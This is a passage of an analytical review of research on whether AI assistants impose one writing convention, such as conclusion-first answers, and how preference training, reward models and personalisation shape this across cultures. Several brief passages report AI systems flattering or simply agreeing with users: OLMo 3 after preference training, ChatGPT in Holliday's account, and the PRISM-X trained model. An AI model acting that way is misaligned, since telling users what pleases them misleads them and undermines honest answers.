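Much of the missing experiment would require few resources. Researchers could have reward models score several hundred pairs of answers that differ only in order, like the two about the lease. They would need to write the pairs by hand, or at least check them carefully, so that neither version sounded unnatural.

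Higher scores for conclusion-first answers would not in themselves be a bias, because most readers might prefer them, so the researchers would also have to compare the scores with the choices of people in different countries. They could then compare the probabilities that the original base model gives to the two versions, which would help show whether the preference existed before anyone labelled the data.

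## Do assistants write in one convention, and did preference training cause it?

A reward model's preferences matter to users only if they show in what an assistant writes. Researchers who compare AI text with human text usually find the AI text more uniform. Uniformity alone doesn't make the text American, since a uniform style may not belong to any country. Almost none of these comparisons recorded where in the text the main point appeared.

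### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested continuations of up to ten words while 65 of the participants typed. The other 53 wrote without help.

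The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were. Identical texts score 1. Indian and American texts on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. A simple classifier that guessed the writer's country from the lists was right 90.6% of the time without suggestions and 83.5% with them.

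Part of this change is in content. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food and Christmas for a festival. Indians who wrote with its suggestions about Diwali said less about worship and more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

The email task is a better test of writing style because its topic isn't cultural. With suggestions, the classifier's accuracy on the emails fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "Indian" every time would have scored 55%, so the suggestions removed most of the differences the classifier had relied on. But there were only 118 emails, and Indians and Americans may also have given different reasons for wanting leave.

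The title's claim about Western styles needs evidence that Indians' writing moved towards Americans', since two groups can also become more alike if both change. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared people who had suggestions with people from the other country who didn't. With suggestions, Indians came 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided writing, and Americans came 0.12 closer to Indians' unaided writing. This would happen if GPT-4o moved both groups towards its own style, and that style was somewhat nearer the American one. Indians also took more of their text from the suggestions (53%, compared with 42% for Americans), which could explain part of their larger shift. The clearest sign of a shift towards American writing is that suggestions made the Indians' vocabulary as varied as the Americans', while the Americans' stayed the same.

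A ten-word suggestion can finish a sentence, but it has little influence on the order of a whole text, so the experiment provides good evidence about wording and subject matter and very little about organisation.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied uniformity on a much larger scale, with more than 880,000 texts, in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). In one part, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers that people had written before ChatGPT's release. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase a text or make it clearer. The meaning barely changed, but across the study's datasets and models the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%. Variance is a squared quantity, so the typical distance from the average fell by about 11–29%.

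They also tracked published writing month by month. After ChatGPT's release, variance in complexity declined in Reddit stories, local news and computer science papers. However, it was already declining in the papers before the release, and the amount of AI text did not predict the decline in local news. The polishing experiment is stronger evidence because it compares the same texts before and after polishing.

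Writing can become less varied within a single country. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions also made Americans write more like other Americans, and Indians more like other Indians, by similar amounts.

### Four models polish 106 essays

Liu and Zhu (2026), in *The Cost of Perfect English*, make the stronger claim that AI editing replaces Chinese students' ways of writing with an Anglo-American academic style. They had two American and two Chinese models polish each of 106 argumentative essays written in English by university students from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. They then counted four features: rhetorical questions and engagement pronouns (such as "we" and "you"), which bring the reader into the argument; hedges such as "perhaps", which soften a claim; and boosters such as "undoubtedly", which strengthen it.

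The table shows the average number per 1,000 words, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| | Engagement pronouns | Rhetorical questions | Hedges | Boosters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' originals | 17.16 (22.86) | 1.11 (2.44) | 7.97 (8.62) | 9.26 (7.26) |
| GPT-4o | 1.92 (5.58) | 0.63 (1.56) | 7.88 (5.83) | 7.21 (5.12) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.55 (3.16) | 0.17 (0.65) | 3.98 (3.75) | 4.91 (4.31) |
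| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.72 (6.61) | 0.83 (2.24) | 8.68 (7.09) | 8.59 (7.08) |
| Qwen-2.5-Max | 3.77 (8.10) | 0.72 (1.96) | 6.50 (6.35) | 7.36 (6.80) |

All four models removed most of the engagement pronouns. One student opened by asking whether restaurants should ban smoking and later wrote, "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." In GPT-4o's version, the question "has sparked considerable debate", everyone acknowledges that second-hand smoke is a severe health hazard, and the student's expression of hatred is gone.

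The prompt is an obvious problem, because Liu and Zhu told the models that a non-native speaker had written the essay and asked for the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse". A human editor with those instructions would probably have cut the hatred too. Liu and Zhu acknowledge this and recommend that future studies include a neutral prompt.

Other evidence suggests that the prompt exaggerated a habit the models already had. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models asked for minimal edits still cut the pronouns in people's essays by 31–56%. People revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Liu and Zhu's models cut engagement pronouns by 73–89%, though the two studies counted different sets of pronouns.

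It is also unclear whether the students' use of "we" and "you" reflected a Chinese writing convention. Liu and Zhu did not compare them with native English-speaking students writing on the same topics, who might address the reader just as often. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Write Like a Student?*, compared 145 student essays with 145 by ChatGPT and found fewer engagement markers in ChatGPT's, especially questions and personal asides. ChatGPT was not correcting Chinese students' drafts in that study, so its impersonal style seems to be a default for essays that it would also apply when revising a chatty writer's work, whatever the writer's country.

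Liu and Zhu also argue that the models compressed the differences between students, but for some features the spread barely changed. DeepSeek reduced the standard deviation for boosters from 7.26 to 7.08, and for rhetorical questions from 2.44 to 2.24. The large reductions for engagement pronouns are partly arithmetic, because no essay can have fewer than zero, and when the average drops to 2 most essays have to be close to it. Relative to the average, the spread grew for three of the four models. The standard deviation was 1.3 times the average in the originals and 2.9 times in GPT-4o's versions, but it fell to 0.7 times in Gemini's. Liu and Zhu attribute the original spread to the students' three regions, but they give no figures by region, so it could just as well come from differences between individuals.

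None of the four counts measures organisation. GPT-4o's editing changed how the writer of the smoking essay addressed the reader, but apparently not how the essay opens. Its version still starts with the question and the debate around it, much as the student's did.

The two Chinese models behaved much like the two American ones. This counts somewhat against the idea that each company's raters pass on their own national style, but the models may have behaved alike because all four were asked for American or British prose. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) made no such request. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, psychological tasks in English and Chinese, such as choosing which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. Neither the developer's country nor the language reliably produced the answers that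 psychologists associate with the corresponding culture. In the emotional tasks, the models had a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant" manner, which Hu and colleagues attribute to preference training. They tested no base models, so they could not check when this manner appeared.

### Another language, another manner

An assistant with a default style in English may behave differently in other languages. Anthropic examined the values Claude expressed in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. The data came from 309,815 conversations over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder. According to hilaryan's newsletter post *One Model, Many Personalities*, Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence in English and Russian. It was briefest and most deferential in Arabic, and most cautious and thorough in English. The Week's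 *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* also mentions more polite phrasing in Arabic.

Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so the differences don't simply reflect what people asked about. But the four dimensions it used captured only about 15% of the remaining variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, and it may label warmth more readily in one language than another. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for such effects and couldn't fully rule them out.

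These are differences in manner, and some would matter to a reader of the lease answers. Contrastive rhetoric doesn't obviously predict them. The Arabic writers Kaplan studied piled up balanced clauses, which is no reason to expect brevity. Claude could have learned a courteous, compact Arabic from Arabic text, example answers or preference labels, and comparing finished models can't distinguish these sources.

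Users can also shift an assistant's default style through prompts. In the experiment with English emails translated for Japanese readers, *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* found that prompts tailored to those readers could improve the translations' cultural fit. How far prompts can shift the style is less certain, since the model that wrote academic prose under a Chinese persona did not produce the patterns contrastive rhetoric predicts.

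### Following a habit through training

Researchers can trace where a habit comes from by giving the same task to copies of a model saved at different points in its training: the base model, a copy that has also learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a copy that has then been through preference training. If the base model already has the habit, the people who later rated the model's responses cannot have introduced it.

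Suppose a base model puts the recommendation first in 60% of its lease answers, rising to 85% after training on example answers and 95% after preference training. The example answers added 25 percentage points and preference training only 10. But preference training works on odds, which rose from 1.5:1 to 5.7:1 and then to 19:1. The example answers multiplied the odds by 3.8 and preference training by 3.4, so on that scale the two stages contributed almost equally. A study that reports only percentages can make preference training look weak because it comes last, when there is little room left for change.

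Base models are also awkward to test because they don't reliably answer questions, and the same model can seem varied or repetitive depending on the prompt. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had base models complete metaphors. Given just the start of the sentence, Llama 3.1 produced many different comparisons for time, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its completions compared time to a river.

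*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that the training text for OLMo 2's base model includes assistant transcripts. A base model trained on such transcripts could pick up the habits of ChatGPT, and of the people who rated ChatGPT, before its own developers collect any preference labels.

Each stage also builds on the one before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths. Some include preference training and others omit it, and it is placed both before and after reinforcement learning. However, all five paths begin with training on example answers, so they can't show how preference training would affect a model that had skipped that step.

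### Where does the narrowing appear?

Most developers release only a finished model, sometimes with its base model. OLMo's developers also publish copies from the stages in between. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, had OLMo 3 models respond 16 times to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used stories by OLMo 2 to estimate how many plausible continuations a model has as it writes.

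| Measure | Model | Change from example answers | Change from preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of meaning | OLMo 3 Think | −62% | −4% |
| Variety of meaning | OLMo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% |
| Plausible continuations | OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| Plausible continuations | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | −14.9% | −25.6% |

Training on example answers caused the larger loss of variety in three of the four models, and preference training did in the other. The two OLMo 3 models, Think and Instruct, went through the same kinds of training with different data. Think's example answers came from two other AI models, which may be why its responses narrowed so sharply. Instruct started from the copy of Think that had already narrowed. It regained some variety when its developers added examples from more sources, so its 38% is a net figure. Versions of OLMo 3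 that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

Some of this loss is welcome, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. On one programming test, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the lost variety was among correct responses. The loss they measured was in the variety of meanings, while the vocabulary of the responses stayed as varied or became more varied.

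Only one of the stage-by-stage studies concerns culture. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked models questions such as which foods people eat every day, without naming a place. Across 24 languages, finished models mostly answered about a country where people speak the language of the question. Otherwise they favoured Japan and the United States.

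The researchers put the English questions to OLMo models from each training stage and measured how evenly the answers were spread over countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. For the smaller OLMo 2 model, the score fell from 0.84 in the base model to 0.63 after training on the example answers, and was 0.64 in the finished model. For the larger one, it fell from 0.77 to 0.65, then recovered to 0.71. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the example answers. At the same stage, however, the models began to mention more countries (151, up from 102, in the smaller model), even as their answers became more concentrated on a few of them. The researchers also caution that base models and finished assistants are trained to respond in different ways, which could itself affect the comparison.

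This study measures the content of answers, which doesn't show how they are organised. For example, a model that writes about Tokyo whenever it can choose the city may organise its answer in any order.

Fortier and colleagues think example answers mostly reveal such preferences in the base model rather than create them. They trained Llama 3.1 on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they later tested, and the model still settled on favourite images. When they added one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river. But five to seven copies of that example, less than 1% of the training examples, were enough to teach it the sandwich comparison. Their conclusion that training on example answers can amplify a pattern but not introduce one therefore seems too strong, especially for a pattern that recurs in thousands of example answers.

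A variation on this experiment is the closest the stage-by-stage research comes to testing the order of ideas. Fortier and colleagues repeated the training with metaphors that put the image before the topic, as in "Like a river, time is…". The favourite images stayed broadly similar, though less dominant. So a few dozen examples could set the order of a sentence without changing most of its content. Putting the conclusion of a whole answer first is a bigger habit, but example answers could plausibly teach it in the same way.

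Studies of style also find that models' writing changes at some point in training after the base model. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) had models continue human texts and compared the style of the results with human writing. A Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall, and OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 also did very well. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which draws on the same research, adds that models matched human styles better in English than in Czech, and that the shifts varied too much by model and genre to amount to a single "AI language". *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises another comparison, in which finished assistants used present participle clauses, such as "seeing the queue, she left", two to five times as often as people did.

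Like Juzek and Ward's comparison of two Llama models, these studies can't show how much of the change came from training on example answers and how much from training on preference labels. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that there is little research on how either stage affects the variety of a model's grammar, let alone the order of its arguments.

### Preference training without raters

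Preference training can change an assistant's manner. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled during preference training. But OLMo's developers used models rather than human comparisons to produce these preferences. For 125,000 pairs, a large model wrote the preferred response and a much smaller model wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

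The example answers came largely from models too. Instruct's sources included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *SCAR* (2024) observed that GPT-3.5's answers tended to share one structure, with bullet points and similar transitions, while human answers varied more.

The best public evidence on training stages therefore comes from models whose preference labels mostly don't come directly from human raters, so it can't show whether raters passed on a convention. The effects of the stages are also hard to separate. If OpenAI's raters taught GPT-4 to put the recommendation first, OLMo could learn the habit from GPT-4's example answers before its own preference training, and a comparison of OLMo's stages would show no effect of preference training.

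## Should assistants adapt to readers' conventions, and can reward models be trained to?

Developers can decide whether an assistant should put conclusions first without knowing how it learned to do so. They could keep one order for everyone and let readers get used to it, or try to give each reader the order that reader expects. The second option has to be technically possible, and most research on culturally sensitive training has dealt with values, facts and manners rather than the organisation of text.

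### One order for everyone?

Kaplan thought the English order was "not a better nor a worse system than any other", but he still wanted foreign students to learn a form that was acceptable "in this time and in this place", because American instructors would mark their term papers. Many people use assistants for similar reasons. Someone in Seoul applying to a university in Chicago wants a letter that its admissions staff will find acceptable.

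Consistency is also useful because frequent users learn where in a response to look for the answer. If the order changed with the language of the question, bilingual users would have to look in different places. Putting the conclusion first also lets readers who want only the recommendation stop after one sentence.

The first argument for adapting is that assistants should serve all readers equally well. If most readers in one country get information in the order they want and most readers in another don't, the second group gets a worse product for the same price. Having to read two extra sentences before reaching a recommendation is a small harm in one answer about a lease, but it could matter more to someone who studies with an assistant every day.

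Adaptation could also help other ways of writing survive. People learn conventions from what they read, and AI suggestions have already made Indian and American writers' texts more alike. A pupil who rarely sees a good essay that puts its conclusion last is unlikely to write one. The appeal to what institutions reward is therefore partly circular, since universities and employers expect a certain form because most of the writing they see has it, and a popular assistant can influence what they see. Kubota's question about who decides which writing counts as standard applies to assistants as well as to teachers.

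### Whose expectations count?

Both sides often overlook the difference between an answer the user will read and a text the user will send to someone else. Suppose a tenant from Osaka asks in Japanese which lease to sign, then asks for an English email requesting an early-exit clause from a landlord in Leeds. The tenant's expectations matter for the advice, but the email is for the landlord to read, so the landlord's expectations matter there. If the assistant fitted both to the tenant's background, it might leave the request until the last line of the email, where the landlord could miss it.

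The same reasoning applies in the other direction. Kong found that Chinese business letters in Hong Kong justified a request before making it, so an English-speaking user writing to a supplier there might do better with a draft that delays the request. The argument from institutions therefore supports fitting a text to its recipient, even when the resulting order is unfamiliar to the user. It has little bearing on how an assistant should answer its own user, because Kaplan was defending what students should write for American instructors, not how anyone should explain things to the students.

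A user may also want the assistant to leave the order of their text alone. A student who asks for a grammar check hasn't asked for a new structure, and reorganising the essay without telling the student does harm if the teacher wants to see the student's own thinking.

Preference labels don't distinguish between these cases. A rater in Ohio who compares two drafts of the email to the landlord has to imagine what the tenant and the landlord would each want.

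### What might an assistant infer from "Iranian"?

An assistant that adapts to readers by nationality risks stereotyping them, though the method seems obvious because a company often knows roughly where its users live. Holliday (2026), in *ChatGPT as naïve but knowledgeably responsive research assistant*, describes asking ChatGPT for a short account of an Iranian woman seeing a doctor about a persistent cough. In ChatGPT's version, she speaks confident English but finds the doctor's direct questions impersonal, because in Iran she might have had tea and small talk first.

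Holliday, who studies intercultural communication, calls this a false stereotype. He had once seen a doctor in Iran about the same complaint and found him as direct as doctors in Britain. The stereotyping continued when Holliday asked for the doctor's clinical report instead. ChatGPT described a hesitant patient who seemed unfamiliar with the expectation to explain her symptoms in detail. When he had earlier asked for a South Asian patient, ChatGPT wrote one who struggled with English, though he hadn't asked for that.

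ChatGPT agreed that it had started from an "orientalist default" (a picture of the East as exotic and passive) only after Holliday challenged the report. This agreement is weak evidence about what caused the stereotype, because ChatGPT agreed with nearly everything he put to it, and he suspected it was reflecting his own views back. He had also asked for an intercultural encounter, which invited a cultural difference. He used the free version, and his conversations ended in March 2025, so a newer model might do better.

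Although ChatGPT was writing about an Iranian here rather than for one, an assistant with this picture of Iranians could easily go wrong if a developer told it to adapt its style to Iranian users. It might open the lease answer with pleasantries and leave the recommendation vague, for a user who wanted neither. Scholars can make this mistake too, as their long use of Kaplan's spiral shows.

Even an accurate national average soon becomes less useful than evidence about the individual. Suppose 70% of country A and 40% of country B prefer conclusion-first answers, and people's choices match their lasting preference 80% of the time. Each choice changes the odds that a user prefers conclusion-first:

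new odds = old odds × P(choice | prefers conclusion-first) / P(choice | prefers conclusion-last)

If a user chooses a conclusion-last answer, the fraction is 0.2/0.8, so the odds fall to a quarter.

| Chance that the user prefers conclusion-first | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing only the country | 70% | 40% |
| After one conclusion-last choice | 37% | 14% |
| After two | 13% | 4% |

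One choice moves the estimate for a user in country A by 33 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between the countries. After two choices, knowing the country changes the estimate by only 9 points. Nationality is therefore most useful for a user's first few questions, when the assistant also has the least evidence that it is stereotyping them.

### A reward model for each country

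Adding raters from neglected countries to one pool may not help, as the earlier example of two groups and one assistant showed. An alternative is to train a separate reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* introduces SCPO, a method for doing this when a country has supplied few labels.

SCPO starts with a general reward model and a country's choices from PRISM. It first discards many of the comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the country's raters, since these teach it little that is new. It then gives each remaining comparison a weight:

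weight = min(1, exp((g(chosen) − g(rejected))/β))

Here g is the general model's score, and β controls how sharply the weight falls (it is not the same as the β in preference training). With β at 1, a comparison has a weight of 0.37 if the general model scores the chosen answer 1 point below the rejected one, and 0.05 if the gap is 3 points. The reasoning is that a mild disagreement may reflect a real cultural difference, while an extreme one is more likely to be a mistake. Some of the responses with the most extreme scores contained obvious faults, such as stray computer code after an answer about cheesecake.

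The table shows how accurately the smaller of two reward models predicted choices, averaged over Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

| Training on a country's choices | All its choices | Choices that went against the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 0% |
| All choices, weighted equally | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only choices that went against the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
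| SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

SCPO's reported gain of up to 7 points is for Mexico, with an untuned version. The reported accuracies imply a Mexican test set of 122 comparisons, so the gain is about eight more correct predictions. On average, the tuned version beat ordinary training by 1.3 points. With a larger reward model, the best version's advantage was under 0.2 points.

The improvement from ordinary training may not be specific to a country either. PRISM's conversations have distinctive topics and very short answers, so a model trained on Canadians' choices might have improved just as much at predicting Mexicans' choices.

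The third row shows that concentrating on what makes a country distinctive made the reward model much better at predicting unusual choices and much worse at predicting the rest. SCPO avoids this by largely ignoring strong disagreements with the general model, which is a serious drawback when the disagreement reflects a rhetorical convention. If the general model scored conclusion-first answers 3 points higher, SCPO would give a rater's sincere choice of the conclusion-last answer a twentieth of the normal weight, the same as a careless click.

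The researchers read some of the heavily weighted comparisons and noticed that many depended on tone, style or depth of explanation, but they didn't measure organisation. Another of their examples comes close to being about the order of ideas. Asked how many countries use the death penalty, one model began with a figure and another began by saying a precise number was difficult to provide. A South African rater scored the first 85 and the second 30, while the general reward model favoured the second. Plenty of people outside South Africa would also have wanted the number, though.

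SCPO requires knowing each user's country and training a separate model for each country. All the data was in English, so the Chilean and Mexican models may not suit people who write to an assistant in Spanish. The researchers warn that treating a country as a culture can hide the views of minorities within it.

### Can a reward model reason like a local?

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they judge, so they can be asked for local standards. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Think-as-Locals, in which the reward model writes cultural criteria for a question and then chooses between two answers. During training, the model gets 1 point for the right choice and loses 1 for the wrong one. It also gets a bonus if its criteria make the right choice more likely than it would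 be with no reasoning.

The CARB benchmark has 8,576 questions about ten cultures, covering common knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A reward model has to find the one suitable answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. On the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions, Think-as-Locals raised a small model's accuracy from 62.6% to 78.8%. Another reasoning method reached 75.5% with a model of the same size and similar training, so the written criteria in Think-as-Locals probably explain only a few points of the improvement.

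CARB tests cultural content. Zhang and colleagues produced its wrong answers by giving language models mismatched cultural information, so a wrong answer can still be well organised. They also regard a reward model as unreliable if merely rephrasing an answer changes its score much. That standard suits a question about a festival, but it would be wrong for the two lease answers, which differ only in arrangement.

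A reward model can answer questions about a culture correctly and still be poor at predicting which texts that culture's readers prefer. Versions of a Skywork reward model built on Gemma picked the right Chinese answer in CARB more than 70% of the time. On WritingPreferenceBench, a Skywork model of the same type and size picked the one of two texts that Chinese readers preferred only 51.2% of the time.

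Written criteria have a clear advantage because people can read and challenge them. If a reward model generated the criterion that Japanese readers expect the conclusion last, a Japanese reader could object. But the training bonus rewards criteria that lead to the labelled verdict, whether or not they are true, so a stereotype that happened to predict the labels would earn it too. Writing criteria for every comparison also takes more computation than producing a single score.

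*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for manners that outputs only a score. The researchers collected about 1,600 norms from existing datasets covering 19 cultures and used AI models to turn them into 4,192 situations in which a person has to decide what to do. Several language models suggested what the person should do, and another AI model, which could see the relevant norm, scored the suggestions from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained the reward model on pairs of suggestions with different scores.

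The suggestions the new model picked from sets of 16 scored 3.92 on average, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for the best general reward model, which was more than 17 times larger. The same AI evaluator produced both the training scores and these scores, which may have inflated the new model's result. But the new model also came first on a separate benchmark, where every general reward model did worse than picking at random.

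Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the model was rewarding more than politeness. They wrote answers that were similar in style, fluency and length but gave different advice. In one situation, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell gift. One answer recommends opening it in front of them, which the dataset lists as the German norm, and another recommends thanking them warmly and opening it later in private. The new model scored the first answer higher, while the general models scored the second higher.

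A test of organisation would reverse this design by keeping the advice the same and changing its order. The training method would be harder to transfer, because it needs a list of norms. "Open the gift in front of the giver" may be a simplification, but it is definite, and contrastive rhetoric has no norms as definite as that. A list based on Kaplan's drawings would include indirectness as a norm for Chinese writers, but the Chinese students studied by Liu and Furneaux were more direct than the native English writers.

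The method needs little human labour and no personal data from users except some indication of which culture applies. Yuan and colleagues caution against using their data to make assumptions about individuals, but a developer would find it hard to avoid such assumptions if the assistant chose its manners by nationality.

### Labels from native speakers

Instead of using a list of norms, a developer could have native speakers judge answers in their own language. For *CARE*, native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rated the cultural appropriateness of 31,700 responses to 3,490 questions about culture on a scale from 1 to 10. *CARE* trained models with DPO on the highest- and lowest-rated response to each question. GPT-4o then scored the models' new answers by how well they matched human reference answers.

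The gains depended on what a model had already learned. A small Llama model's score on Chinese questions rose from 3.8 to 4.9, but a Mistral model stayed at about 2.3 on Japanese ones. Preference labels can show which of a model's answers people like, but they are a poor way to teach it facts about a festival that rarely appeared in its training data. The order of an answer might be easier to teach, since a model that can write a recommendation at the start can also write it at the end.

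CARE's labels usually helped more than general preference datasets with 3 to 17 times as many pairs. Models trained on them also improved on most of the other cultural tests they were given, without losing general ability. So adapting an assistant to one group doesn't have to make it worse for everyone else, at least when the adaptation adds knowledge.

An assistant can learn more about Japanese customs without serving American users any worse. But it can't put the same recommendation both first and last, so a default order that suits one reader may annoy another.

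CARE didn't test organisation, but its data might still be useful for studying it. Models wrote the answers in the reader's own language, whereas the answers in the Community Alignment survey were translated. Researchers could mark where the main point comes in each answer and check whether ratings were higher when it came earlier or later, controlling for accuracy and length.

They would learn about very few readers, though. The main annotators were two Chinese, two Arabic and five Japanese speakers, and a comparison of national preferences needs several dozen people per group. Additional native speakers agreed closely with their ratings on a sample of questions, but people can agree about whether an answer describes a custom correctly and still disagree about how that answer should be organized. The native speakers who wrote new questions were international students, who had probably learned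 more than one way to write an essay.

### Learning from each person

Personalised training avoids having to decide which group a user belongs to. *PRISM-X* tested it by training a Llama model on choices from the original PRISM study, then bringing back 530 participants from 52 countries two years later. Each person talked to four versions without knowing which was which.

For the personalised version, the researchers gave each participant a code of ten learned "soft tokens", strings of numbers that the model receives before the prompt. Each code mixes patterns shared across all users, so the model can combine what it learns from one person with what it learns from others. A second version learned from everybody's choices without codes. The third was the original Llama with a prompt describing the user, and the fourth was the original Llama alone.

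| Version | Chosen after the first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Training on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

On a rating scale of 0 to 100, personal codes added only about 1.5 points over training on everyone's choices. The researchers suggest that people share many preferences. They also point out that the model trained on everyone's choices could learn to answer different kinds of questions differently, which may already have suited the people who asked them.

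Reply length explains part of the results. The two trained versions gave longer replies, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a first reply by 1.57. Personalised prompts produced the shortest replies, which accounts for much of their poor results. Training also made the model slightly more likely to flatter people and act like a friend. Participants favoured both tendencies, though neither is obviously good for them in the long run.

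PRISM-X measured flattery, friendliness, specific detail and willingness to take a position, but not where a reply put its main point. The short PRISM answers used for training contained little evidence about how people like longer explanations to be organised. The method also needs past ratings that the company can link to a particular person. The original PRISM participants supplied about 45 ratings each, and a new user would have none.

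The researchers tested whether simulated users could replace those ratings by giving GPT-4o each participant's profile and having it play that person. Overall, its ranking of the four versions was close to the participants' ranking. But it identified a participant's favourite version only 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations, and 32% when it held its own. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

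The simulated users were also very sensitive to presentation order. In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o ranked the version it saw first as the best 45% of the time, and the version it saw last only 7% of the time. Researchers should therefore be wary of using GPT-4o to simulate Korean readers when testing whether Koreans prefer conclusion-last answers.

### Asking the user

Written instructions need no training data. The crudest ones describe who the user is. In PRISM-X, prompts based on demographic details such as age, gender and employment got an average rating of 52. Prompts that also summarised the person's stated preferences and past choices got 59, about the same as the original model. The models were fairly small, and a stronger one would probably use the information better.

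Cultural prompts can help, but their effects are inconsistent. CARE tested role-play prompts, which ask a model to answer in an assigned role. These raised a Qwen model's score on Chinese questions from 7.3 to 7.9, a larger gain than preference training produced, but lowered a Gemma model's score on Arabic questions from 5.3 to 4.1.

"Give your reasons first and your recommendation last" is a better instruction than "answer as you would for a Japanese reader" because it doesn't rely on a stereotype and anyone can check whether the assistant followed it. An assistant could show a new user the two lease answers and ask which they prefer, then ask separately who will read any text it drafts.

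People seem comfortable being asked about their preferences. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or personality. Their preferences were also fairly stable. When shown what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still described what they wanted, although nearly half made some edits.

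Asking readers which style they prefer also has drawbacks. Many people will skip the question, and others may not know what they like until they have read a dozen answers. One setting may not be enough, because someone who wants the recommendation first when choosing a lease may want a slower build-up to the conclusion when learning philosophy.

If a reward model scores conclusion-last answers lower even when the user asks for them, training will push the assistant to ignore that request. Developers could correct this without deciding what any culture prefers. They could pair the two lease answers with a prompt that asks for the recommendation last and label the conclusion-last answer as preferred, then reverse the label for a prompt that asks for it first. None of these papers tried this, but a few thousand such pairs would be cheap to produce and would require no information about where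 anyone comes from.
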